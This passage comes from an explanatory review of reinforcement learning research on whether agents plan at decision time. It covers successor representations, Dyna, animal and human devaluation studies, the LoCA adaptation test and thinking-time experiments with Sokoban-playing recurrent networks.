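The second repair is a form of Dyna. The agent stores each transition it experiences, and between decisions it draws stored transitions at random and uses them to update M. Each update assumes that the agent will take the best next action under the current rewards, not the one it took at the time. In the Left/Right task, one such update after the transition change would use A's corrected row to recompute the row for taking Left in S. That row would then predict Y, giving Left a value of 1. A second update would give Right a value of 10.

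After the larger reward appeared, this agent performed 10,000 updates and then took the shortest path to it. It also passed the other two tests, as did Dyna-Q when it had enough updates. With too few, Dyna-Q failed all three, while the successor version still passed the reward test that needed no change in M. The tests are all-or-nothing by design, and Russek and colleagues report that no parameter setting lets a failing algorithm pass. The tests don't show how many updates a larger environment would require, but Russek and colleagues expect that an agent there would need a better way to choose which transitions to replay.

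### The same tests on people

Adapting to a change in rewards had long counted as evidence that animals and people use an internal model. The successor representation weakens that inference, because it lets an agent adapt to such changes without a one-step model. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, therefore tested people on changes in both rewards and transitions.

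Their first experiment is close to the Left/Right task, except that it has two starting states in place of two actions. Each of 58 participants played twenty games with three phases:

1. Participants watched sequences of three images, each ending in a reward, until they had learned which sequence paid more. They then rated which starting image they preferred.
2. The sequences began at the middle image. In some games the two final rewards had swapped, and in others the middle images now led to each other's endings. In control games nothing had changed.
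3. Participants rated the two starting images again, without having seen them since the first phase.

The reward change and the transition change both reverse which starting image is better, by the same amount. Participants shifted their ratings more after a reward change than after a transition change (t = 2.89, p < 0.01), and took longer to answer after a transition change. In control games their ratings barely changed.

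A pure successor agent would not have shifted after a transition change, but the participants did. I estimated rough effect sizes by dividing the reported t values by the square root of the sample size. The reward change differed from the control by about 1.3 standard deviations and the transition change by about 1.2, while the two changes differed from each other by only about 0.4, so people mostly coped with both. Momennejad and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mixture of successor predictions and look-ahead, and the slower answers to extra computation when the stored predictions are wrong.

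Participants didn't reach the learning criterion sooner in one condition than in the other, which counts against the objection that a changed route is harder to learn than a changed payment. In a second experiment, Momennejad and colleagues had participants choose their way through rooms in a castle. One condition was like the rat's missed 9, where only a reward changes but the successor agent should still fail. The researchers interpret the two studies together as evidence that people store long-run predictions of states.

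The studies favor that interpretation over a mixture of stored values and accurate look-ahead, which would handle both changes equally well. They are less clear on whether people correct a successor representation by looking ahead or by replaying memories between the phases. They also don't settle how people acquire such predictions. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that researchers have often assumed people learn them with an update like the one above, but calls the question open.

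### Successor features

A table with a row and a column for every state is hopeless for chess or camera images. Barreto and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, generalised Dayan's idea by describing each state with a list of features and storing the expected future total of each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of the totals:

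Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here ψ(s, a), the successor features, lists the expected totals, and w contains the weights. Suppose X holds 10 units of food, and Y holds 1 unit of food and 4 of water. Without discounting, Left has successor features of 10 food and 0 water, and Right has 1 food and 4 water. A hungry agent puts all its weight on food, compares 10 with 1, and goes Left. If it becomes thirsty and moves all its weight to water, it compares 0 with 4 and goes Right, without learning anything new about the maze.

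The agent can also keep successor features for several policies. When the weights change, it evaluates each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that the classic policy improvement guarantee extends from one policy to several. They also prove a version of the intuition that an agent should do well on a new task if it has met a similar one. If the rat had kept successor features for an earlier policy that visited the box now holding 9, it would evaluate that policy, find the 9, and turn right. If no stored policy visits the box, the rat still turns left.

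The follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), found that the guarantees don't require the new reward to be an exact weighted sum of the features, and that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features. An action's successor features are then its values under each of those rewards. The agent stores several values for each action, where the practised agent stores one, and combines them to suit the current task. The column of M for X likewise lists what every state would be worth if X gave a reward of 1 and nothing else gave any.

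That makes it less surprising that these methods adapt quickly to new rewards. The 2019 paper reports finding good policies for unseen tasks "almost instantaneously". *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* (2023) found that the best methods of this family performed nearly as well as an agent trained for each new reward.

### Planning with long-run predictions

An agent with successor features can switch between policies, but the basic version evaluates each policy as if the agent would follow it forever. Newer systems predict what happens if the agent follows one policy for a while and then another. They replace the table of visits with a model that generates possible future states. *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction* (Janner, 2021) describes this kind of model for continuous environments.

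Such a model samples a state where an agent might stop if it followed a policy and stopped at each step with probability 1 − γ. It does this without simulating the steps in between. If γ is 0.99, the agent stops after 100 steps on average, so multiplying the average reward in the sampled states by 100 estimates the value of following the policy.

In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind for a collection of existing policies and for many horizons. The model learns from recorded transitions, partly from the actual next state and partly from its own prediction of what follows that state, much as the successor table does. Learning from its own predictions lets errors build up, and Farebrother and co-workers reported in 2025 that earlier models of this kind became biased over long horizons. The 2026 version also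 trains the model to make its predictions over long and short horizons agree.

To evaluate a plan, the system samples a state that the first policy might reach, then samples a state that the second policy might reach from there, and so on. It adds the rewards in these states with weights that reflect how long each policy is in charge. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the first policy has a horizon of about 10 steps before the second takes over for good. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.9, so with rewards r₁ and r₂ in the two sampled states, one sample of the plan's value is

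100 × (0.1 r₁ + 0.9 r₂)

Averaging many samples gives the value of the whole sequence. On simulated navigation and object-manipulation tasks, planning over policies consistently did better than using the same policies alone. On long tasks, it improved on planning single actions with a one-step model by an average of 200%. A large gain is plausible because a one-step model has to feed its output back into itself hundreds of times on such tasks, and its errors compound. But these experiments changed the task, not the environment. A jump learned before the Left/Right transition change would still land in X, and the planner would still go Left.

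### Whether a stored prediction of states is a model

Unlike the textbook's model, M doesn't directly predict the next state and reward. Carvalho and colleagues distinguish predictive models, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, from predictive representations, which store the answers to certain questions. They put the successor representation in the second group and call it a compilation of the transition matrix. Russek and colleagues are unsure whether learning M counts as model-free, since M is "a sort of long-run transition model".

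The mathematics supports both descriptions. Carvalho and colleagues write that M discards information about individual transitions, which is too strong for a small task with an exact M. Inverting M gives I − γT, and hence every transition probability under the policy, though not the transitions for actions that the policy never takes. The successor agent doesn't perform this inversion, and after the transition change the result would be impossible. With the rows for A and B corrected but the row for S out of date, inverting the undiscounted table for the policy of going Left would give a probability of −1 for moving from S to Y in one step.

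The altered-prediction test shows more clearly how the agent chooses. If someone edits the Left row so that it no longer predicts a visit to X, the successor agent compares 0 with 1 and goes Right. It therefore represents which states will follow an action and uses that representation when choosing, whereas the practised agent represents only a total. On timing, this makes the successor agent closer to the look-ahead agent. It evaluates actions at decision time, but it does so by looking up predictions it made earlier in the background.

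Each row of the successor representation predicts the long-run visits that follow if the agent takes one action and then behaves as before. The successor agent therefore cannot work out what would happen if it went Left and then did something unusual. It evaluates only its first action, whereas Bush and colleagues require an agent to evaluate a sequence of actions. It seems to meet the necessary condition if a model is allowed to predict long-run visits, and even then to plan only one decision deep.

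Farebrother and colleagues' system has a stronger claim to be planning. It puts together sequences of policies, predicts where each sequence would lead, and compares the results, which fits the strict reading of planning with whole policies in place of single actions. The horizon of its model is adjustable. With a horizon of one step, the model is an ordinary model of the next state, and with a long horizon it resembles M. Anyone who counts the one-step version as a model but not the long-horizon version would have to say at what horizon the agent stops planning.

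## What happens when the goal or the world changes

Changing the task after learning seems a natural way to test whether an agent consults a model, and psychologists were doing this with animals before Sutton built Dyna. In a procedure called outcome devaluation, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. The rat then returns to the lever. In the standard version, no food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new by pressing. If it presses less, it has combined two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad.

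### Devaluation and the two-step task

Rats with moderate training tend to press a lever less after its reward is devalued. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) report in *Navigation through the complex world* that extensively trained rats often keep pressing as before. If researchers disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, these rats stay sensitive to devaluation. Researchers call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the persistent behaviour habitual.

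Daw, Niv and Dayan formalized this contrast in a 2005 paper as a competition between two systems. One searches through a model when the animal has to choose, and the other looks up stored values. In their account, the brain follows whichever is less uncertain. Early in training that is the search, because a model makes better use of limited experience. After long training the stored values are reliable, while a search through many steps still accumulates errors, so habit takes over.

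Contrary to this account, sensitivity to devaluation doesn't show that the animal looked ahead when it was at the lever. The rat learns that the food is bad hours or days before the test, so it could have revised a stored value for pressing in the meantime. The Dyna agent did this in the Left/Right task once it had run enough simulated updates.

Daw, Gershman, Seymour, Dayan and Dolan introduced a test in 2011 that doesn't rely on a single change. In their two-step task, a person first chooses between two options. Each leads to one of two second-stage states, usually its own but sometimes the other's. There the person chooses again and may win money, with chances that drift slowly. Suppose Left leads to A 70% of the time and to B otherwise, and Right does the reverse. If V(A) and V(B) are the current values of the two states, a model gives

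Q(Left) = 0.7 V(A) + 0.3 V(B)

Q(Right) = 0.3 V(A) + 0.7 V(B)

Both states start with a value of 0.5. The person goes Left, lands in B by the rarer route, and wins, which raises V(B) to 0.6. Left is now worth 0.53 and Right 0.57, so a person using the model switches to Right. A person who simply strengthens whatever preceded a win goes Left again. Daw and his co-workers found that people fell between the two. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but rare transitions also affected their next choice, as a model would predict.

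Akam, Costa and Dayan objected in 2015 that a habit could produce the same pattern. A habit links a situation to an action, and the situation can include what happened on the previous trial. After enough practice, an agent can learn by trial and error to go Right whenever the last win came in B. It then switches after a rare win without using transition probabilities. The objection applies most strongly to animals that perform the task thousands of times, since a person who plays a couple of hundred trials has less opportunity to learn such rules.

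Mugan and colleagues also argue that when an agent groups situations into broad states and actions into long chains, planning and habit would produce very similar behavior. They expect neural activity at the moment of decision to distinguish the two. It should represent the goal ahead if the animal is planning and its present situation if it is following a habit.

Even someone who uses the transition probabilities need not use them while choosing. In the several seconds between trials, an agent could run one simulated update for each first-stage action and store the values 0.53 and 0.57. On the next trial, it would only have to compare them.

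### Revaluing between decisions

In 2014, most theories had the brain's model-based and model-free systems competing for control of each choice. Gershman, Markman and Otto proposed that year that the two cooperate as in Dyna, with a model training the stored values that control behaviour. To test this, they had participants learn a sequence of choices, then learn separately that the payoffs at the later stage had changed, and finally choose again at the start.

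If people planned only when making the final choice, what they were doing beforehand should matter little, as long as they had learned the facts. In the experiments, a demanding second task reduced how far people revised their first choice, and a short rest reversed much of this effect. This is consistent with people practicing through simulation between tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the second task may also have weakened people's memory of which choice led where, and rest may have helped by strengthening that memory for use at the final choice.

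Later studies looked for this practice in brain activity. Momennejad, Otto, Daw and Norman (2018) scanned people's brains during rest periods in a revaluation task. People who showed more signs of replaying earlier parts of the task during rest were more likely to change their choices appropriately afterwards. Liu, Mattar, Behrens, Daw and Dolan (2021) used magnetoencephalography, which measures brain activity at the scale of milliseconds. They found that after people received a reward, their brains replayed paths they had not just taken, in reverse order and with about 160 milliseconds between states. This replay went with more efficient learning about those paths. These correlations don't prove that the replay changed the values, but a separate habit system that learned only from what just happened would not explain them. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for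 neuroscience*, notes that animals can also learn offline during sleep from what they experienced while awake.

Mattar and Daw's 2018 theory of replay makes decision-time and background planning harder to separate, because in their account a single rule produces replay that looks like each. They proposed that the brain replays whichever experience would most improve future choices. This depends on how much an update would improve the choice in a state, and on how soon and how often the animal expects to be in that state. Just after a surprising reward, the first quantity dominates and replay runs backwards from the reward, which looks like background planning. Just before a run, the second dominates and replay runs forwards from where the animal is, which looks like decision-time planning.

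Some observations do favour computation at the choice point. Mugan and colleagues describe a maze in which rats must turn left, turn right or alternate, and the rule changes without warning. Early in learning, the rats pause at the junction and look back and forth. With experience they pause less and their paths become uniform, but the hesitation returns when the rule changes. An animal that had already revised its policy before reaching the junction would have no obvious reason to hesitate there, although the rats might also hesitate because they are unsure, without doing any planning.

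If an agent has time between learning of a change and acting on it, updates from simulated experience can produce the same switch in behavior as look-ahead. The switch is therefore evidence that the agent used a model at some point, but not that it used one when it chose its action.

### The local change adaptation test

Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the idea to test artificial agents. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced a setup called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two endings, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. Around T1 is a zone that an agent can enter but not leave. The experiment has three phases:

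1. The agent trains everywhere until it has learned the task, and from most places it heads for T1.
2. T1 now pays 1. The agent trains only inside the zone around T1, so it experiences the new reward but nothing of the rest of the world.
3. The agent trains everywhere again with the new rewards, and the researchers periodically stop its learning and check whether it goes to T2.

An agent that has already spread the news beyond the zone should go to T2 from the start of the third phase. The score, called regret, adds up the shortfall:

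regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

where fᵢ is the fraction of test episodes in the i-th check that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. If the checks come every 1,000 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then 1, the regret is 1,500.

Lower regret means faster adaptation. In a small grid world, a model-based agent that fully recomputed its values at every step had a regret of 0, even when the researchers made it learn slowly, while Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500. MuZero, which had recently set records on Atari games, was tested on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its regret was about 2,200 at best, well above zero but lower than the 7,300 of a model-free method.

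Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the scoring in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They argued that the amount of retraining an agent needs in the third phase is a poor measure of model use, since any learner improves when it can visit the whole world. In their version, researchers freeze the agent at intervals, including during the second phase, and measure its average return from starting points across the whole world. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases, and non-adaptive if it does so only in the first. The test is inconclusive if the agent never masters the original task.

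The results don't follow the division between planning at decision time and planning in the background.

| Agent | How it chooses | What it does between choices | After the local change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based, random updates | Looks one step ahead with its model | Updates the values of states drawn at random | Adapts |
| Table-based, current-state updates | Looks one step ahead with its model | Updates only the value of its current state | Fails |
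| Table-based, two-step model | Looks two steps ahead, assuming its old behaviour | Updates the values of states drawn at random | Fails |
| MuZero | Tree search | Trains on states it has visited | Falls short of full adaptation |
| PlaNet | Searches over action sequences | Trains its model | Fails |
| DreamerV2 | Runs its policy | Trains its policy in imagination | Fails |

The first two agents both choose actions by consulting a one-step model, and they learned the original task about equally fast. Only the first, which also practised on states it wasn't visiting, changed its behaviour outside the zone. Since both agents looked ahead equally far, background planning explains why one passed and the other failed. A deeper search might have let the second agent pass too, because a search that reaches T1 and T2 doesn't need stored values.

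MuZero's result has a similar explanation. Wan and colleagues attribute part of it to a value function that learns only from visited states. MuZero's search depth supports this explanation. It ran 50 simulations per move, and each simulation typically extends the tree by one state, so the tree could be at most about 50 steps deep. The car needed 80 to 120 steps to reach a terminal state, so the search had to rely on stored values at the edge of the tree, and those values still reflected the old reward.

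The two-step agent failed for the same reason as the successor representation. Its predictions assumed its old behaviour, which was to go to T1. Sarsa, a model-free method, did better after the change than the two table-based agents that failed. It kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the other two mostly wandered back and forth.

### Passing the test

PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed instead because their models were wrong. Both train on a buffer of stored experience, and after the change, a large buffer still holds thousands of records in which T1 gives a reward of 4. Wan and colleagues tried clearing the buffer when the reward changed, but the network then forgot what it had learned about the rest of the world, which the new data didn't cover. They concluded that adaptive agents with neural networks would have to overcome this kind of forgetting, which researchers had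 studied for decades without fully solving.

Within a year, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) proposed a workaround in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. Their agent deletes old records only from the neighbourhood of new ones. When it receives a reward of 1 at T1, it deletes old records about T1 and keeps those about T2. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all passed. DreamerV2 had failed with ordinary buffers because it predicted the rewards wrongly. With a large buffer, it predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, so even perfect planning with that model would usually lead to T1 instead of T2, where the reward is 2. With a small buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but had forgotten that T2 gives any reward.

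*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model into parts instead. The agent groups states by reward, which gave it one part for T1, one for T2 and one for everywhere else. When it meets a reward that doesn't fit, it clears the data for that part and retrains only that part's reward predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster this way than with local forgetting, and the agents also passed harder versions, with random noise in the rewards and a T1 zone that became slippery after the change.

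These successes came in fairly small tasks, but they mean the failures of 2020 and 2022 are no longer evidence against model-based agents in general. They also show that LoCA reveals little about when an agent plans. PlaNet searches before it acts, while Dreamer and deep Dyna-Q don't, yet all three failed with a bad model and passed with a good one. The researchers froze the agents' parameters during the tests, so deep Dyna-Q switched to T2 by using values that already included the change.

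Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues write that adapting in this way is impossible without an internal world model. That claim is probably too strong, unless "world model" also covers long-run predictions. An agent that kept successor features for two policies, one that goes to T1 and one that goes to T2, would only have to lower the weight on T1 from 4 to 1 to prefer T2 from most of the map.

More recent work studies how agents adapt when the physics changes, which they usually do by relearning. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) doubled gravity for a simulated walker controlled by DreamerV3. When the agent kept training on its full replay buffer, its return averaged only 256 between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change. Discarding the old data but keeping the networks raised the average to 459, a partial recovery from about 900 before the change. The gravity results come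 from one task and three runs that shared a starting point. Under a milder change, the agent recovered without discarding data, and discarding it hurt performance.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best treatment of old data also depends on whether the original dynamics come back. When they permanently halved the strength of the walker's actuators, training on only the newest 10,000 transitions gave a return of 323, against 177 with the full buffer. When the original strength kept coming back, the newest 10,000 transitions gave 290 and the full buffer gave 481. Old data biases the model more when the change is larger, but discarding it leaves the agent with fewer samples.

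These agents kept training their policies over tens of thousands of frames in the changed world. A model-free agent could also adapt under those conditions, perhaps more slowly. This kind of recovery is therefore some evidence of how well an agent learns, but almost none of whether it uses its model when it acts.

### A test with no idle time

A test that separates the two uses must prevent background planning. The agent's parameters and stored values stay fixed, it learns about the change only when it must choose, and it has no spare computation for states unrelated to the choice. In the Left/Right task, the agent could arrive in S and find a sign that reads "A now leads to Y, and B to X". Dyna goes Left because it has had no chance to update its table, while an agent that looks two steps ahead can use the sign and goes Right.

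LoCA meets only the first condition. It freezes the agent for evaluation, but by then the agent has spent the whole second phase training on the changed reward. Van Seijen and colleagues deliberately ignored computing time, although they noted that neuroscientists sometimes use decision time as a clue to how someone is deciding.

The test should change where actions lead, because the successor agent can handle an announced reward by changing one number. The change should also come several steps after the choice. Otherwise, an agent with stored state values could pass by looking one step ahead.

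An agent could still run simulated updates between reading the sign and acting, but limiting its computation would leave it too few to change its choice. Suppose the changed link is ten steps away, in a world with 10,000 pairs of states and actions. The change must spread back through ten table entries in order. If each update draws a pair at random, each entry takes 10,000 draws on average, or 100,000 for all ten. An agent that simulates two ten-step routes from its current state needs only 20 predictions. With a budget of a few hundred, only the second agent can switch routes. The first agent would also succeed if it concentrated its updates on the routes ahead of it, but by Alver and Precup's rule it would then be planning at decision time.

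When an agent with frozen weights fails to adapt to a change in its goal or world, the failure is hard to interpret because the agent may still be planning, but with an outdated model. PlaNet, for example, predicts reward with a trained network, so it couldn't use a sign pointing to a new goal unless it had already learned to read such signs. It would search as thoroughly as before and still go the wrong way. The test is fair only to agents whose models can take the change as an input, such as a map showing which doors are shut.

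A success is also ambiguous if the agent has seen such signs in training. If there is one sign with two possible messages, the agent can learn by trial and error which way to go for each, much like the habits that Akam, Costa and Dayan described. The changes therefore have to be new to the agent and too numerous to memorise. Twenty doors that can each be open or shut give 1,048,576 layouts, so an agent that trained on 1,000 of them has seen about 0.1%. If it then finds its way through new layouts at the first attempt, it isn't recalling a memorised answer, but it might have learned general rules that work for most layouts without predicting a route, as a chess network may recognise a good move without working out the moves that follow.

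The conditions are probably impossible to meet with people. No one can freeze a person's learning, and a strict time limit only helps if look-ahead is quick and replay is slow. But at the 160 milliseconds per step that Liu and colleagues measured, replaying a route through three states takes about a third of a second, which is short enough to happen between reading a sign and pressing a button.

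## Whether extra thinking time shows decision-time planning

An experimenter can also keep the task the same and give the agent more time. They hold the observation fixed, let the agent compute for a few extra steps before its first action, and check whether it does better. The agent gets no new information about the task while it waits, so any improvement has to come from the extra computation.

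The Left/Right task illustrates why extra thinking time should distinguish a planner from a stored policy. An agent with a correct model but poor stored values chose badly when it looked one step ahead and well when it looked two, so extra time can help it. The practised agent only compares two action values, so extra time won't change its choice, even if one of the values is wrong.

A policy stored in a table is a fixed function of the state, a = π(s). A planner's choice also depends on k, the amount of computation it has done, so a = π(s, k). If an agent's results improve as k grows, it isn't just looking up an answer, but it might be doing something other than planning.

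As in the test with no idle time, the experimenter has to freeze the agent's parameters and stored values, or a Dyna agent could pass by making simulated updates during the wait.

### Sokoban networks with time to spare

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the test for networks trained without a model. Its agents played Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Their networks are recurrent, and each layer keeps a memory laid out as a grid, like the board. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over from one move to the next.

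Guez and colleagues made the trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the networks solved about 5% more levels with the extra steps. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory has no spatial layout, did not improve.

Guez and colleagues asked how to describe a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge it by its behaviour rather than its inner workings. They looked for three properties: coping with a huge variety of layouts, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. A complete table of a perfect planner's moves would cope with every layout but gain nothing from extra time, so the third property is the most useful for deciding whether a policy has inherited more than the planner's results.

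Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network for about two billion steps and examined what the extra time changed. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and its performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Their breakdown shows that the gain is a balance of improvements and losses:

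| Outcome with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| Newly failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

With the extra steps, the network solved about 29% of the levels it had failed without them and failed about 3% of those it had solved. Since every move incurs a small penalty, a higher return on a solved level usually means fewer wasted moves.

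On the newly solved levels, the network without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four moves too early. In one example, it pushed the wrong box first and then blocked another box from reaching its target. With thinking steps, it dealt with the blocking box first and solved the level. Look-ahead should prevent such mistakes, because an early push looks good immediately but causes problems later. In another example, however, thinking steps made the network backtrack more and solve a level less efficiently.

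The network also sometimes gains time to compute by walking in a loop early in a level without touching a box, even though each move reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to wait for six steps, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced individual loops with an equal number of thinking steps, the network followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the networks waited, but the total time they spent waiting or looping stayed about the same.

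The loops make the test's baseline harder to interpret. A network given no thinking steps may still take extra time before its first important push, so the test measures only the gain from time added beyond that. A network that already waits long enough on its own could gain nothing from forced waiting.

An explicit search can use far more time than this. On the hardest levels, Guez and colleagues found that a large network solved 80% in under 48 minutes of evaluation, while a tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours. These are different agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, but it suggests that the networks' gains from extra time taper off while some solvable levels remain unsolved.

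### How the gain varies with difficulty and training

If extra thinking steps let a network look further ahead, levels that require more foresight should need more of them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels their network solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. Bush and colleagues tested their network on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels with zero to five thinking steps (up to 15 extra ticks). It did better with thinking steps on both sets.

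Natural levels differ in many ways besides depth, so Bush and colleagues also designed levels with a trap. The agent starts next to a box, which is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target brings an immediate reward but seals the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. The agent has to push the first box out of the way instead. They made 80 of these levels for each of four corridor lengths and recorded how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of them.

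| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The researchers' write-up gives the second length as 6 in one place and 4 in another. Every four extra squares of corridor required about one more thinking step, or three ticks, so the network's computation seems to advance by a little more than one square per tick. The researchers also designed a related set of 200 trap levels in which the obvious first push would be fatal. The network solved none of these without thinking steps and the vast majority with them, but this doesn't show that thinking steps matter as much in ordinary play.

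The medium levels are also a selected sample. Guez and colleagues filtered levels according to whether an earlier network could solve them, and for the medium set they trained that network with its memory reset at every step. The set may therefore contain an unusually high share of levels that require carrying computation over from one step to the next. The 5% gain is real, but it may be larger than the gain on a random sample of levels, nearly all of which leave little room for improvement.

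Taufeeque and colleagues found that the number of thinking steps the network needed on a level was only weakly related to how hard the level was for A*, a standard search algorithm. They measured that difficulty by counting the positions A* examined. A* explores the most promising positions first, judging them by the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves remaining, which the researchers based on each box's distance to its nearest target.

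The weak relation is evidence that the network doesn't work like this version of A*, but we can learn little from it about whether the network plans. A*'s count depends heavily on how good its estimate is, and a level in which every box is near the wrong target will mislead A* much more than a search that works backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues say their evidence is compatible both with search and with a network that keeps refining a single plan.

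The gain also changes during training. Taufeeque and colleagues compared success with eight thinking steps and with none, and found that most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million, then stayed flat on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The network's success rate on medium levels rose from 47.9% after 100 million steps to 76.6% after two billion. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learned when to take time on medium levels. It might also have learned patterns that make some of the look-ahead unnecessary, and we can't tell which from the size of the gain.

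Bush and colleagues tested their network after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and found that the gain from extra thinking time emerged at about the same time as the plans they could decode from the network's memory. But they measured the gain by counting levels that the network failed by default and solved with five thinking steps, without subtracting levels that it solved by default and failed with the extra steps. In Taufeeque and colleagues' breakdown, this method would give a gain of 6.87%, while the net gain is 4.64%. Any disturbance that changes the results on borderline levels would produce some apparent gain under this method, so a small gain measured this way is weak evidence of planning.

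They also found gains in two networks of other shapes after 100 million steps of training. Both applied nine layers before each move. The first had nine layers and ran through them once, and it solved 5.3% more medium levels with five thinking steps. The second had one layer that it ran nine times, and it solved only 0.8% more. The second was also the weaker player, solving 84.9% of ordinary unseen levels compared with 94.2% for the first. It may not have learned anything that benefits much from repetition.

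### Rival explanations

A recurrent network's memory starts blank at the beginning of each level and changes with every tick:

hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x)

Here x is the fixed observation and hₖ is the memory after k ticks, from which the network chooses its action. If the memory takes several ticks to settle, early actions will be worse than later ones, even if the network only recognises patterns. In the Sokoban networks, each layer combines information from a square and its immediate neighbours, so detailed information moves one square each time the network applies a layer. Nine layers per move are enough for information to cross the board in a straight line, but perhaps not for the network to combine everything on the board.

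The corridor results count against settling as the whole explanation. All the boards were the same size, so the memory should take about as long to settle with a short corridor as with a long one, but the network needed more time for longer corridors. The plainer network's failure to improve is also some evidence that having a memory isn't enough, but it is a weak control. Networks of that type played much worse in general. A larger version solved 74% of ordinary levels, while the standard spatial network solved 99%. The plainer network may have failed to improve because it had learned too little.

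Seeing the board several times could also help without any planning if a single look were unreliable, just as people read a blurred sign better on a second look. This seems unlikely in Sokoban because the networks' inputs were almost impossible to misread. Bush and colleagues gave their network a list of exactly what was on each square, and Taufeeque and colleagues used one coloured pixel per square, with a different colour for each type of object. The explanation is more plausible for a robot that works from camera images, where a few extra frames could reduce noise.

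Plain iteration could also explain the benefit of extra time, and it is harder to rule out. Many computations take several rounds to finish without predicting the effects of actions. For example, someone can solve a maze on paper by repeatedly filling in dead ends until only the route is left. Larger mazes take more rounds, and stopping early leaves wrong turns open. A network that did this would do better with more time and need more time for longer corridors, which is the pattern that seemed to favour look-ahead in Sokoban. But it would never represent what happens if the agent takes a particular sequence of actions. Adding two long numbers digit by digit also takes more steps for longer inputs, and it is even further from planning.

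In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal and Emam (2022) trained a recurrent network on 9×9 mazes and their solutions, then ran it for more iterations on larger mazes. It reliably solved 59×59 and 201×201 mazes without further training. They describe this as learning a scalable algorithm, but the results don't show whether the algorithm follows possible routes, fills in dead ends or does something else.

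Filling in dead ends probably counts as planning by Sutton and Barto's definition, because it turns a map into a route. On the strict reading, planning requires the agent to predict the consequences of its possible actions, and success rates can't show whether it does. Better evidence would have to show that the intermediate results are predictions about the agent's own future and that changing them changes what it does.

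### When a planner gains nothing, or gets worse

Extra thinking time can make a planner's choice worse if its model is wrong. Suppose A now leads to Y and B to X, and the look-ahead agent has corrected its stored state values to 1 for A and 10 for B, but its model still has the old routes out of A and B. If it plans one step ahead, it goes Right and gets 10. If it plans two steps ahead, its model wrongly predicts 10 for Left and 1 for Right, so it goes Left and gets 1.

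Other planners have little or nothing to gain from more time. The rat in the two-turn maze can search everything in six updates, so a seventh adds nothing. A network that already solves 99% of levels can improve by at most one percentage point. Extra time may also not help when a stored policy already favours the best move, as in a well-trained MuZero, whose search usually picks the same move as its policy network. In these cases, a lack of improvement shows that the agent doesn't need more time, but it doesn't show how the agent chooses its moves.

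Some systems can't use extra thinking time even if they need it. PlaNet, which searches over action sequences, would gain nothing from standing still if its program always ran the same number of search rounds. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with no memory between moves. It starts again from the same board at every thinking step, so the extra steps can't change its answer. The researchers could still decode its future box movements about as well as those of the recurrent network. The thinking-time test can therefore miss look-ahead that fits within a single pass through the network.

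Bansal and Emam found that the behaviour of recurrent networks of this kind can also degenerate when they run for many iterations, and called the problem "overthinking". They proposed an architecture that keeps an explicit copy of the puzzle in memory so that the network can't forget it, and reported that their changes prevented the problem.

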